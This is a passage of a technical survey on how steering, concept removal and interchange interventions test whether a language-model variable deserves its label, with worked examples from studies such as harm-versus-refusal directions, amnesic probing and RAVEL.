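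These effect sizes compare one steered output with another, so they would also be small if neither vector did much. This is a real concern for the most striking pair, two sentiment vectors for Llama with a cosine of −0.54 and a $d$ of 0.19. The random vectors may also have been too short compared with the steering vectors to make a difference. Braun provides independent support from 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well on average, and tended to succeed or fail on the same datasets.

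*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction that separates two sets of activations well also tends to steer well. But this is a correlation, and the model may not use the separation that the researchers measured. The part of a direction that can be used to detect a property may even be unrelated to the part that changes the output.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that encodes whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the value along the number direction is −1 for both because both words are singular. A researcher takes the direction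 halfway between the neuron's direction and the number direction, and gives "man" the value that "woman" has along it. This interchange intervention moves the activation from (−3, −1) to (0, 2). The number value is now positive, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are".

The model appears to choose the verb by gender, although the gender neuron has no effect in normal operation. Sutter and colleagues found similar combinations in pretrained models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that producing the predicted behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to deserve its label.

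### A question with the answers reversed

A steering experiment is more informative when the two candidate labels predict opposite answers from the model. Harm and refusal are a good pair because chat models learn to refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. A direction from harmless to harmful requests therefore also runs from accepted to refused requests, and either label would fit it.

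Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied these two concepts in Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-instruct-8B and Qwen2-instruct-7B. In a chat prompt, fixed marker tokens follow the user's instruction and signal the start of the model's reply. Earlier work had usually read activations at the last of these markers. Zhao and colleagues also read them at the last token of the instruction, because they suspected that the model detects harm there and determines whether to refuse only at the markers.

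At each layer and position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused ($\mu_{\text{ref}}$) and for harmless requests that it accepted ($\mu_{\text{acc}}$). They then gave each new activation $h$ the score

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{acc}})$$

which is positive if $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. The requests behind the two averages can't decide between the labels, so the researchers scored requests that the models had handled wrongly. Some were harmless but refused, often because they used a violent word in an innocent sense, such as a question about how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. Others were harmful but accepted.

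| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |

The table shows averages. At the end of the instruction, the pattern held across the layers of all three models. At the last marker, it appeared in early layers in Llama3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama2. So "harm" is the better label at the end of the instruction, and "refusal" is the better label at the last marker.

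The refused harmless requests are also evidence that the variable at the end of the instruction doesn't simply track vocabulary. If it did, the word "strangle" should have placed them among the harmful requests. The accepted harmful requests are weaker evidence at the last marker. Most of them came from a different dataset than the refused harmful ones, because the models refused nearly everything in the datasets that supplied those. The accepted requests might therefore resemble harmless ones because they are milder, rather than because the model accepted them.

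Zhao and colleagues next computed a harm direction from activations at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from those at the last marker, each as a difference between averages. The cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama2, but ordinary steering didn't distinguish them. In Llama3, adding the harm direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. The harm direction was much less effective than the refusal direction in Llama2 and Qwen2. Both the "harm" and "refusal" labels predict refusals, because a model that judges a request harmful will normally refuse it.

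The researchers therefore appended a question to each request: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because a model might begin to comply with a request by saying "Certainly" and begin to refuse by saying "No".

| Harmless request | Prediction if the added direction encodes harm | Prediction if it encodes refusal |
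|---|---|---|
| On its own | Refusal | Refusal |
| Followed by the question | "Certainly" | "No" |

Without steering, the right answer for a harmless request is "No". As the researchers added the harm direction to Qwen2, more of its answers changed to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, its answers generally stayed "No".

The unchanged answers alone are weak evidence, because a vector with no effect would also leave "No" in place. Subtracting the refusal direction is more informative, because it tended to change the model's answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". If that direction encoded harm, subtracting it should make a harmless request seem even more harmless, and the answer should stay "No". For harmful requests, where "Certainly" is the right answer, subtracting the harm direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

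The harm direction made the model refuse ordinary requests but answer "Certainly" to the added question. A direction for agreement, or for the word "Certainly", would have pushed the model the same way in both tasks, so the harm direction can't simply be a direction for saying yes either.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. They added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the markers, because it had almost no effect otherwise. The opposite results could therefore depend partly on where they steered. In a further experiment, which reduces this concern, they computed directions from harmless to harmful requests at several token positions and added each one only to the tokens before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction changed the most answers to "Certainly" in both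 Qwen2 and Llama3. They also had to adapt the question's wording to each model, because these small models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original request.

"Harm" may also be too general a name. The harm direction for one category of requests (hate, harassment and violence) had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The researchers subtracted each category's harm direction from requests in this category and counted how often Qwen2 then answered "No", using the best layer for each direction. The category's own direction and the one for adult content produced "No" every time, but the direction for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time, and the average across all categories was 52%. If these directions all encoded harm in general, they should have produced "No" more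 often.

The inverted question distinguishes harm from refusal, but not harm from wrongdoing. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with other versions of the question, which asked whether the prompt encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards. A request for advice on climbing a cliff without a rope would help separate the two, since it is dangerous but not wrong.

### What else moves

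A steering experiment that measures only the named concept can't detect changes in other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* reports an experiment that measured four concepts at once. The researchers used a grammar to generate sentences labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. When they read the features without changing them, most seemed to track a single concept, although a probe generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could.

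For each value of a concept, such as past tense, they chose the feature that correlated with it most strongly. They set this feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the last layer then measured how the log odds of every value changed, where the log odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in value $j$ when the researchers steer the feature for value $i$, the feature's selectivity is

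$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where the sum covers only the values of the other concepts. For instance, if steering the past-tense feature changes "past" by 3 and the values of voice, sentiment and domain by a total of 6, its selectivity is 0.5.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training data. For a typical feature, the side effects therefore added up to more than the intended effect. Each side effect could still be modest, because the sum covers about eight values. At a selectivity of 0.45, for example, the average side effect on each of eight values is 28% of the intended effect. Some features were much more selective, with values of up to 1.29.

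Each feature moved several concepts by itself, and the features hardly interfered with one another. When the researchers steered two features at once, the result almost exactly matched the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00.

A feature can look separate from others when a researcher reads it and still have side effects when the researcher changes it. Suppose the tense feature has the direction (1, 0.5) and the sentiment feature has the direction (0, 1). If their activations are $t$ and $s$, the network's activation is $(t,\; 0.5t + s)$. An autoencoder can recover both features perfectly by reading $t$ from the first entry and subtracting half of it from the second to get $s$. But suppose later layers treat the second entry as the sentiment. In ordinary text, where $t$ is 0 or 1 and $s$ is −3 or 3, tense changes that entry by at most 0.5, which hardly matters.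 If a researcher sets $t$ to 5, the entry changes by 2.5, almost enough to turn a negative sentence neutral.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, analyse this kind of overlap in a simplified linear model. One term in their upper bound on the disturbance grows with the square of the steering strength and with the average squared overlap between feature directions. To reduce the disturbance, they trained an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlap, then fine-tuned the model with the autoencoder in place. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with a feature for the prefix "aqua" in a word problem about writing letters. The model called the letter writer Aquaman but still reached the right answer, 624.

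This is more useful for making a model easier to steer than for labelling the original model's features, because the fine-tuning changed the model. Perpendicular directions also don't guarantee separate effects, since later layers may respond to both concepts along the same direction.

A side effect doesn't necessarily refute a label. In the example, the tense feature does encode tense, and it affects sentiment only at strengths that ordinary text never produces. But defending the label this way raises doubts about using steering as evidence.

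### States the network never produces

If steering puts a network into a state that no input would produce, the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such states are common. Adding differences between average activations, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping values along a learned direction all moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some published experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

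Many departures from the natural distribution of activations are harmless. If later layers ignore the added vector, the output stays the same, however unnatural the new activation is. So researchers can safely leave the natural distribution along the same directions that prevent them from finding a unique steering vector. A departure is also harmless if later layers use only a variable's sign and the intervention changes only its size.

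Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. In their numerical example, an activation has four entries, and three units compute

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

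The network answers A if the three add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. There are two natural activations for each answer. Subtracting the average B activation from the average A activation gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
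| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), steered to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), steered to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes both B answers to A, but in the fifth row the change comes entirely from $u_3$, which is 0 for every natural activation. The result supports the claim that the vector makes the network answer A, but not that the network normally distinguishes A from B in this way.

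An intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a context number. The steered activation in the fifth row gives A when the context number is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Natural activations never give C when the number is below 1. A researcher who tested only context numbers below 0.75 would miss this problem, and nobody can test every context.

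Their proposed remedy applies to interventions that researchers train, such as a search for the direction along which to swap values. Suppose an intervention is meant to give a variable the value "plural" while leaving everything else alone. The researchers average the natural activations that already have that combination of values, which gives a target $h_{CL}$. Training then penalises the altered activation $\hat{h}$ for being far from the target:

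$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

The researchers added a small multiple of this penalty to the usual training objective, which rewards the predicted behaviour. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In a small artificial network that they trained, the distance between the altered and natural distributions was 0.032 under the usual objective alone and 0.007 under the penalty alone, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training.

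But the penalty applies equally to harmless and pernicious departures, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. The target can also be unnatural. In the numerical example, the two A activations average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which sets all three units to 0 and makes the network answer B.

For ordinary steering, a researcher can replace the straight line with a path through natural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) applies this approach to questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" The researchers fitted a curved surface to the model's activations and steered along it. The outputs resembled the model's normal ones more closely than those from straight-line steering did.

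Another option is to measure how far steering moves the activations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steered activations in the model Gemma 3 had a cosine of more than 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times their length. Natural activations from different trials varied in length by about as much, but their cosines mostly lay between 0.997 and 1.000, so a cosine just above 0.99 could still be unusual. The study's better argument is that the interventions caused similar shifts at several token positions but affected the output at only one of them, which general disruption would not explain.

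### Controls for a steering test

The most common control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If adding it has the same effect, the steering vector has no special role. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used both a random vector and the part of that vector perpendicular to the steering vector, which removes any accidental overlap.

Two changes of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved activations in Pythia-410M the same distance by either rotating or rescaling them (stretching or shrinking). The activations were typically 15 to 25 long. At a distance of 1, rotation increased the model's prediction error 42.9 times as much as rescaling did, and at a distance of 20 the ratio was 1.4. On a test of subject-verb agreement, however, rescaling was more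 disruptive, reducing accuracy by 20.4 percentage points at a distance of 5, compared with 1.6 for rotation.

A random direction is also a weak control. If most directions have little effect on later layers, a random push will usually do little, and almost any direction that affects the output will look special by comparison. A stricter control is a direction computed in the same way for a different concept, preferably the rival. Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction was such a control for their harm direction, and it was informative because it also had strong effects.

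Researchers should test several steering strengths, including negative ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models stronger steering as moving activations further from their natural region, so that later layers process them less reliably. An effect that appears only at high strength could result from this unreliable processing. The label has better support if a small push has some effect, a larger push has more, and a negative push has the opposite effect. Braun notes that steering often has no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others, which an average can hide.

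The last control is a measure of coherence, such as the model's accuracy on unrelated questions under the same steering. It helps distinguish a change in judgement from damage to the model. In the inverted-question task, for example, a model that produces nonsense will output "No" less often, which a researcher who counts only that word could mistake for a change in judgement. Counting "Certainly", "No" and all other replies separately would show the rise in other replies.

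## What does removing or swapping a variable show?

Researchers can remove a variable to test whether the model depends on it, or swap in its value from another input to test whether the variable controls the answers its label predicts. Both tests can make an unused variable look essential, and removal can also make a heavily used one look irrelevant.

### Amnesic probing

BERT is an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. A probe can read many grammatical properties from BERT's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses these properties. The method has four steps.

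1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech.
2. Remove the probe's directions from the activations. For a direction $w$ of length 1, this replaces $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, which leaves the probe nothing to read.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new probe is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common answer.
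4. Let the model predict words from the altered activations and measure how much accuracy falls.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Removing directions can harm a model regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed equal numbers of random directions. The table gives results for the last layer. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94% because it could see the word it had to predict.

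| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing information about part of speech from BERT's vectors did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases start did no damage, although a probe could read it well (guessing would score 59%). The result for grammatical role means little, because removing it took out 738 of 768 directions, and losing that many directions of any kind ruins the vectors.

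The kind of error is better evidence for the label than the size of the drop in accuracy. When the word was masked in BERT's input, removing part-of-speech information changed predictions of "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but on nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. A model that has lost part-of-speech information should make such errors.

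The phrase result is harder to interpret because BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries before the last layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. But when a property is removed from an earlier layer, later layers can restore it. After the researchers removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could read it again, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. INLP removes what a linear probe can read, but a network can compute a property from parts that a linear probe for that property can't detect. The Othello network's activations, for example, contain a disc's colour only as the product of whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is.

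### Removing everything, and nothing else

An ideal removal is complete, leaving no trace of the property, and selective, leaving everything else intact. To check selectivity after removing part of speech from BERT, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct part of speech back as an extra input and retrained the layer that predicts words. Accuracy rose to 97%, about what the same retraining achieved without any removal. When they ran the same check for grammatical role, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so that removal had destroyed other information too.

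Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain how such damage arises. Suppose a classifier distinguishes surgeons from nurses using two activations. The first is 1 for a surgeon and −1 for a nurse, and the second is 2 for a man and −2 for a woman. The classifier uses only the sign of the first, so it ignores gender. A researcher then trains a gender probe on data in which most surgeons are men and most nurses are women. The probe partly learns profession as well, and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction has the following effect.

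| Person | Before removal | After removal | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | nurse |
| Female surgeon | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | surgeon |
| Male nurse | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) | nurse |
| Female nurse | (−1, −2) | (0.32, −0.24) | surgeon |

The classifier now misclassifies most people. Under amnesic probing, this drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the classifier had been using gender. The removal has also made the classifier treat male and female surgeons differently, which it didn't do before.

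Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe trained to read gender may also use profession, even when the gender entry alone would classify everyone correctly. Common training methods end up maximising the margin, the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest examples. If profession helps to separate those examples, giving it some weight in the probe widens the margin.

They confirmed this with classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it had the same value throughout their training data. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP should not have reduced its accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. Accuracy fell below 60% for two tweet classifiers when the concept was the author's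 gender or race. Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem, because in a test with artificial text the partly altered classifier relied on the concept more than the original had.

This weakens the positive results for BERT. Parts of speech correlate strongly with particular words, so a part-of-speech probe is likely to pick up other information that helps to predict those words. The random control can't detect this, because random directions don't tend to line up with such information. Gentler methods reduce the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes only the differences between class averages. Random removal did more harm than INLP did in two of three cases, but it never did more harm than the newer methods.

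Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured completeness and selectivity. They used BERT and sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They altered BERT's activations to change the number (singular or plural) of the subject, then used separate validation probes to read the number of both nouns from the altered activations. They had trained these probes on different sentences, chosen so that the two nouns' numbers were unrelated.

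Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a property has $k$ possible values, a complete removal should leave the validation probe giving each of them a probability of $1/k$. Completeness and selectivity are

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, \text{uniform}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{Q}, Q)}{m}$$

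where $\hat{P}$ is the probe's output for the subject after removal, $Q$ and $\hat{Q}$ are the outputs for the other noun before and after, and $m$ is the largest change that was possible. Suppose that after removal the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 for the subject. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$. If the probability of "plural" for "keys" drops from 0.9 to 0.7, then $\delta$ is 0.2, $m$ is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.78. Canby and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, called reliability, which here is 0.53. Doing nothing at all would be perfectly selective, but its reliability would be 0.

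In BERT's last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, making a singular subject plural. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity 0.72. When a value is changed rather than removed, completeness is 1 minus the distance from the intended result, so the two completeness scores aren't exactly comparable. Canby and colleagues also point out that every English subject has a grammatical number. No sentence produces an activation with the number missing, so the validation probes were never trained on one. Their outputs on such activations may be unreliable, which is a reason to prefer changing a value to deleting it.

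Selectivity is still harder to achieve than completeness. Methods that could change a value along a curved path were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, but in the last layer their selectivity was only about 0.4, compared with completeness of 0.73 to 0.89. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports that a new method achieves perfect completeness but not perfect selectivity.

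### When removal changes nothing

A model may use a variable even if cleanly removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, studied which language a model replies in. In each of the 24 layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav found which of the main directions of variation best separated English from Chinese sentences. Adding this direction at layer 17 raised the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts from 0 to 0.949. A push towards English at layer 18 reduced the share in replies to Chinese prompts from 0.890 to 0.003. Random pushes of the same length had little effect.

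Removing the direction in an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese at 0.890. Removing it at the last layer cut the share to 0.176, and the replies shifted strongly towards English. In Llama-3.2-1B, removal at the last layer similarly cut the share from 0.934 to 0.26. A researcher who tested removal only in the middle layers would have concluded that the model doesn't use the language direction, even though steering along it there can change the language completely. Some Chinese remained even after removal at the last layer, and Srivastav reports that Spanish was harder still to suppress. Steering at the last layer also tended to produce repetitive text, so some of the drop might be general disruption.

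*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) uses simple algebra to show why removing a variable and swapping it can give different results. Suppose a model replies in English if a score is positive and in Chinese if it is negative. The score is the sum of two copies of a language signal. Each copy is 3 on an English prompt and −1 on a Chinese prompt, so the score is 6 on English prompts and −2 on Chinese ones.

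| What the researcher does to the Chinese prompt | Score | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 − 1 = −2 | Chinese |
| Removes one copy | 0 − 1 = −1 | Chinese |
| Swaps in one copy's English value | 3 − 1 = 2 | English |

Both copies are in use, but removing either one leaves the reply unchanged. In general, removing a copy changes the score by that copy's value on the current input, while swapping it changes the score by the difference between its values on two inputs. Either change can be large when the other is small. Removal can therefore understate a variable's importance, and swapping can overstate it, as in this example, where swapping makes each copy seem to control the language by itself.

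A network may also compensate for the removal. Khemais mentions evidence that later layers change their behaviour after researchers remove an attention layer. The example doesn't require any such change, because the second copy is already active.

Researchers can avoid some of these false negatives by removing a direction from every layer, because later layers could otherwise restore it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this at all 80 layers of a model. The number of derailed replies fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one set of prompts and from 23 to 5 on another. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed replies, respectively.

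How well a model predicts text is a finer measure of its behaviour than which language it writes in, because prediction can get worse long before the model switches language. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that removing two features per layer specific to one language from Llama 3.1 8B made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on others.

Sometimes removing a variable changes nothing because no change would be expected even if its label were correct. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), switching off up to 200 "language neurons" in Qwen3-4B never produced Chinese replies to English prompts, whereas adding a language direction did. But there is no reason to expect a model that has lost its language signal to start writing Chinese, particularly if English is its default. Switching off the neurons on Chinese prompts would be a fairer test.

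### Does removing a probe's circuit test the concept?

A researcher can also remove the features that feed into a variable. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model recognises a concept by the same route it uses to choose its next word. For instance, a model might recognise that a quotation in a harassment report is toxic and still continue with the harmless word "removed".

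They replaced the model's feed-forward networks with sparse features that reproduce the networks' outputs. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the score of a linear probe, and then which contributed to the model's preferred next token. They removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, and then those that appeared in both. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

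| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe trace only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Output trace only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

This is a double dissociation for toxicity, but the separation is much weaker for truthfulness. It was absent in Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the probe-only features left the truthfulness score unchanged at 0.11.

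The toxicity result is little evidence that the removed features encode toxicity, because the researchers used the same probe's score to choose the features and to measure the effect of removing them. If the probe actually detected swear words, the trace would find features that respond to swear words, and removing them would lower the score while often leaving the next token unchanged. The table would look much the same, but the label "toxicity" would be wrong. Palit and colleagues trained the probe on pairs of contexts meant to separate toxic intent from keywords, which helps, but the removal doesn't test whether the probe learned that distinction.

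The tokens didn't change, so perhaps the model isn't using the probe-only features, although they might still affect a later word. A better test would be to remove the features, ask the model whether the quotation is toxic, and see whether its answer changes. It would also include harmless texts that contain swear words and toxic texts that don't.

In part of *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) avoided this circularity by measuring task performance. They trained small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology. In one task the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They looked for one set of neurons whose removal would harm performance only on the first of these two tasks, and another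 set whose removal would harm performance only on the second.

In one type of network they found no such sets. Their index of double dissociation, which rises with selective harm and falls with collateral damage, was 0.00. When they removed groups of directions instead of neurons, the index rose to 0.37 for perpendicular directions and 0.47 when the directions did not have to be perpendicular. So a network can have separable parts even if none of its neurons is specialised.

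The abstract describes similar dissociations in vision and language models, but Saha and colleagues tested those by checking whether inputs close together along certain directions shared a property, such as an image's style. This shows that the information is separable, not that the model uses it separately. Even in the recurrent networks, the result shows only which directions each task needs. The directions needed for comparing stimuli might encode the stimuli's strengths, the difference between them or the coming response.

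### Swapping a city's country

A swap, or interchange intervention, usually tests a more specific prediction than removal, because the variable's label implies what the model's new answer should be. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built from such predictions. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, each with several attributes. A city's attributes are its country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

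Suppose a researcher thinks that a variable in a language model encodes a city's country. The model normally completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France". The researcher records the variable's value while the model processes "Tokyo is a large city", then substitutes it for the value in the Paris prompt. If the label is right, the completion should change to "Japan", and the same swap in "People in Paris speak" should still give "French".

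In numbers, let the model's activation have two entries, the first for country and the second for language. Paris is (0, 0) and Tokyo is (10, 10), and later layers give the Japanese answer when an entry is closer to 10 than to 0. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, swapping along it gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{Paris}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{Tokyo}} - v \cdot h_{\text{Paris}})\,v.$$

With $v = (1, 0)$ the result is (10, 0), so the model answers "Japan" and "French", as it should. With $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ the result is (11.2, 8.4), and the model answers "Japan" and "Japanese". A researcher who tested only the question about the country would have accepted both directions.

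RAVEL therefore has two scores. For an attribute $A$,

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \text{share of swaps after which the answer about } A \text{ is the other entity's}$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \text{average, over the other attributes, of the share of answers that stay the same}$$

and the overall score is the average of the two. Suppose a "country" variable changes the country in 90% of cases, while the language stays the same in 20% and each of the other four attributes in 70%. The cause score is 0.9, the isolation score is $(0.2 + 4 \times 0.7)/5 = 0.6$, and the overall score is 0.75. A swap that did nothing would score about 0.5, with perfect isolation and no effect on the target.

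That makes the published scores look modest. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B. On entities not seen in training, features from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%, slightly worse than doing nothing. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions until swapping along them gives the predicted answer, scored 56.5%. The best method, a version of DAS that also trains for isolation, scored 60.1%. It scored 65.6% when the entities had appeared in training and only the wording of the prompts was new.

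No method could isolate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent were separable. Failed isolation is therefore not always the method's fault, and it doesn't necessarily show that a variable's label is wrong. If a model infers a city's language from its country, changing the "country" variable for Paris to Japan should also change the language to Japanese, even if that variable encodes only the country.

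Cities in multilingual countries would help test whether a variable encodes only the country or also the language. Geneva and Zurich are both in Switzerland, but people mainly speak French in Geneva and German in Zurich. If the variable encodes only the country, replacing its value for Geneva with its value for Zurich should change neither the country nor the language the model outputs for Geneva. If the language changes to German, the variable carries information about language that doesn't come from the country.

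### A swap through a dormant pathway

Each value in an interchange intervention is natural, but the combination of old and new values may not be, which is also a problem with steering. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a case in which such a combination makes a direction look important when the network seems not to use it. The direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. A swap along this direction reads the difference between two inputs from the disconnected part and writes some of it into the dormant part.

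Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it comes entirely from the third unit. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5. If the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ in the first set is replaced with the one from the second, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then $0 + 4 + 1 = 5$, exactly what the network gives for the input 5, even though the swap didn't change the third unit.

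Removal doesn't expose the problem. Removing the same direction from $(x, 0, x)$ leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, so the output is 0 for every input. The direction therefore appears both sufficient and necessary for copying.

Makelov and colleagues propose to detect such cases by discarding the disconnected part of a direction and swapping along only the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, they call the original result an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied this test to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the right answer. The direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, because some combinations of the second and third units cancel in the output. Swapping along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

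The same calculation gives 2.6 for the suspicious direction, so it scores higher than the correct one. If the researcher first stretches the remaining part to length 1, both directions give exactly 5 and both pass, so neither version of the test can tell them apart. Wu and colleagues expected stretching to make the discrepancy worse, but in this network it removes it.

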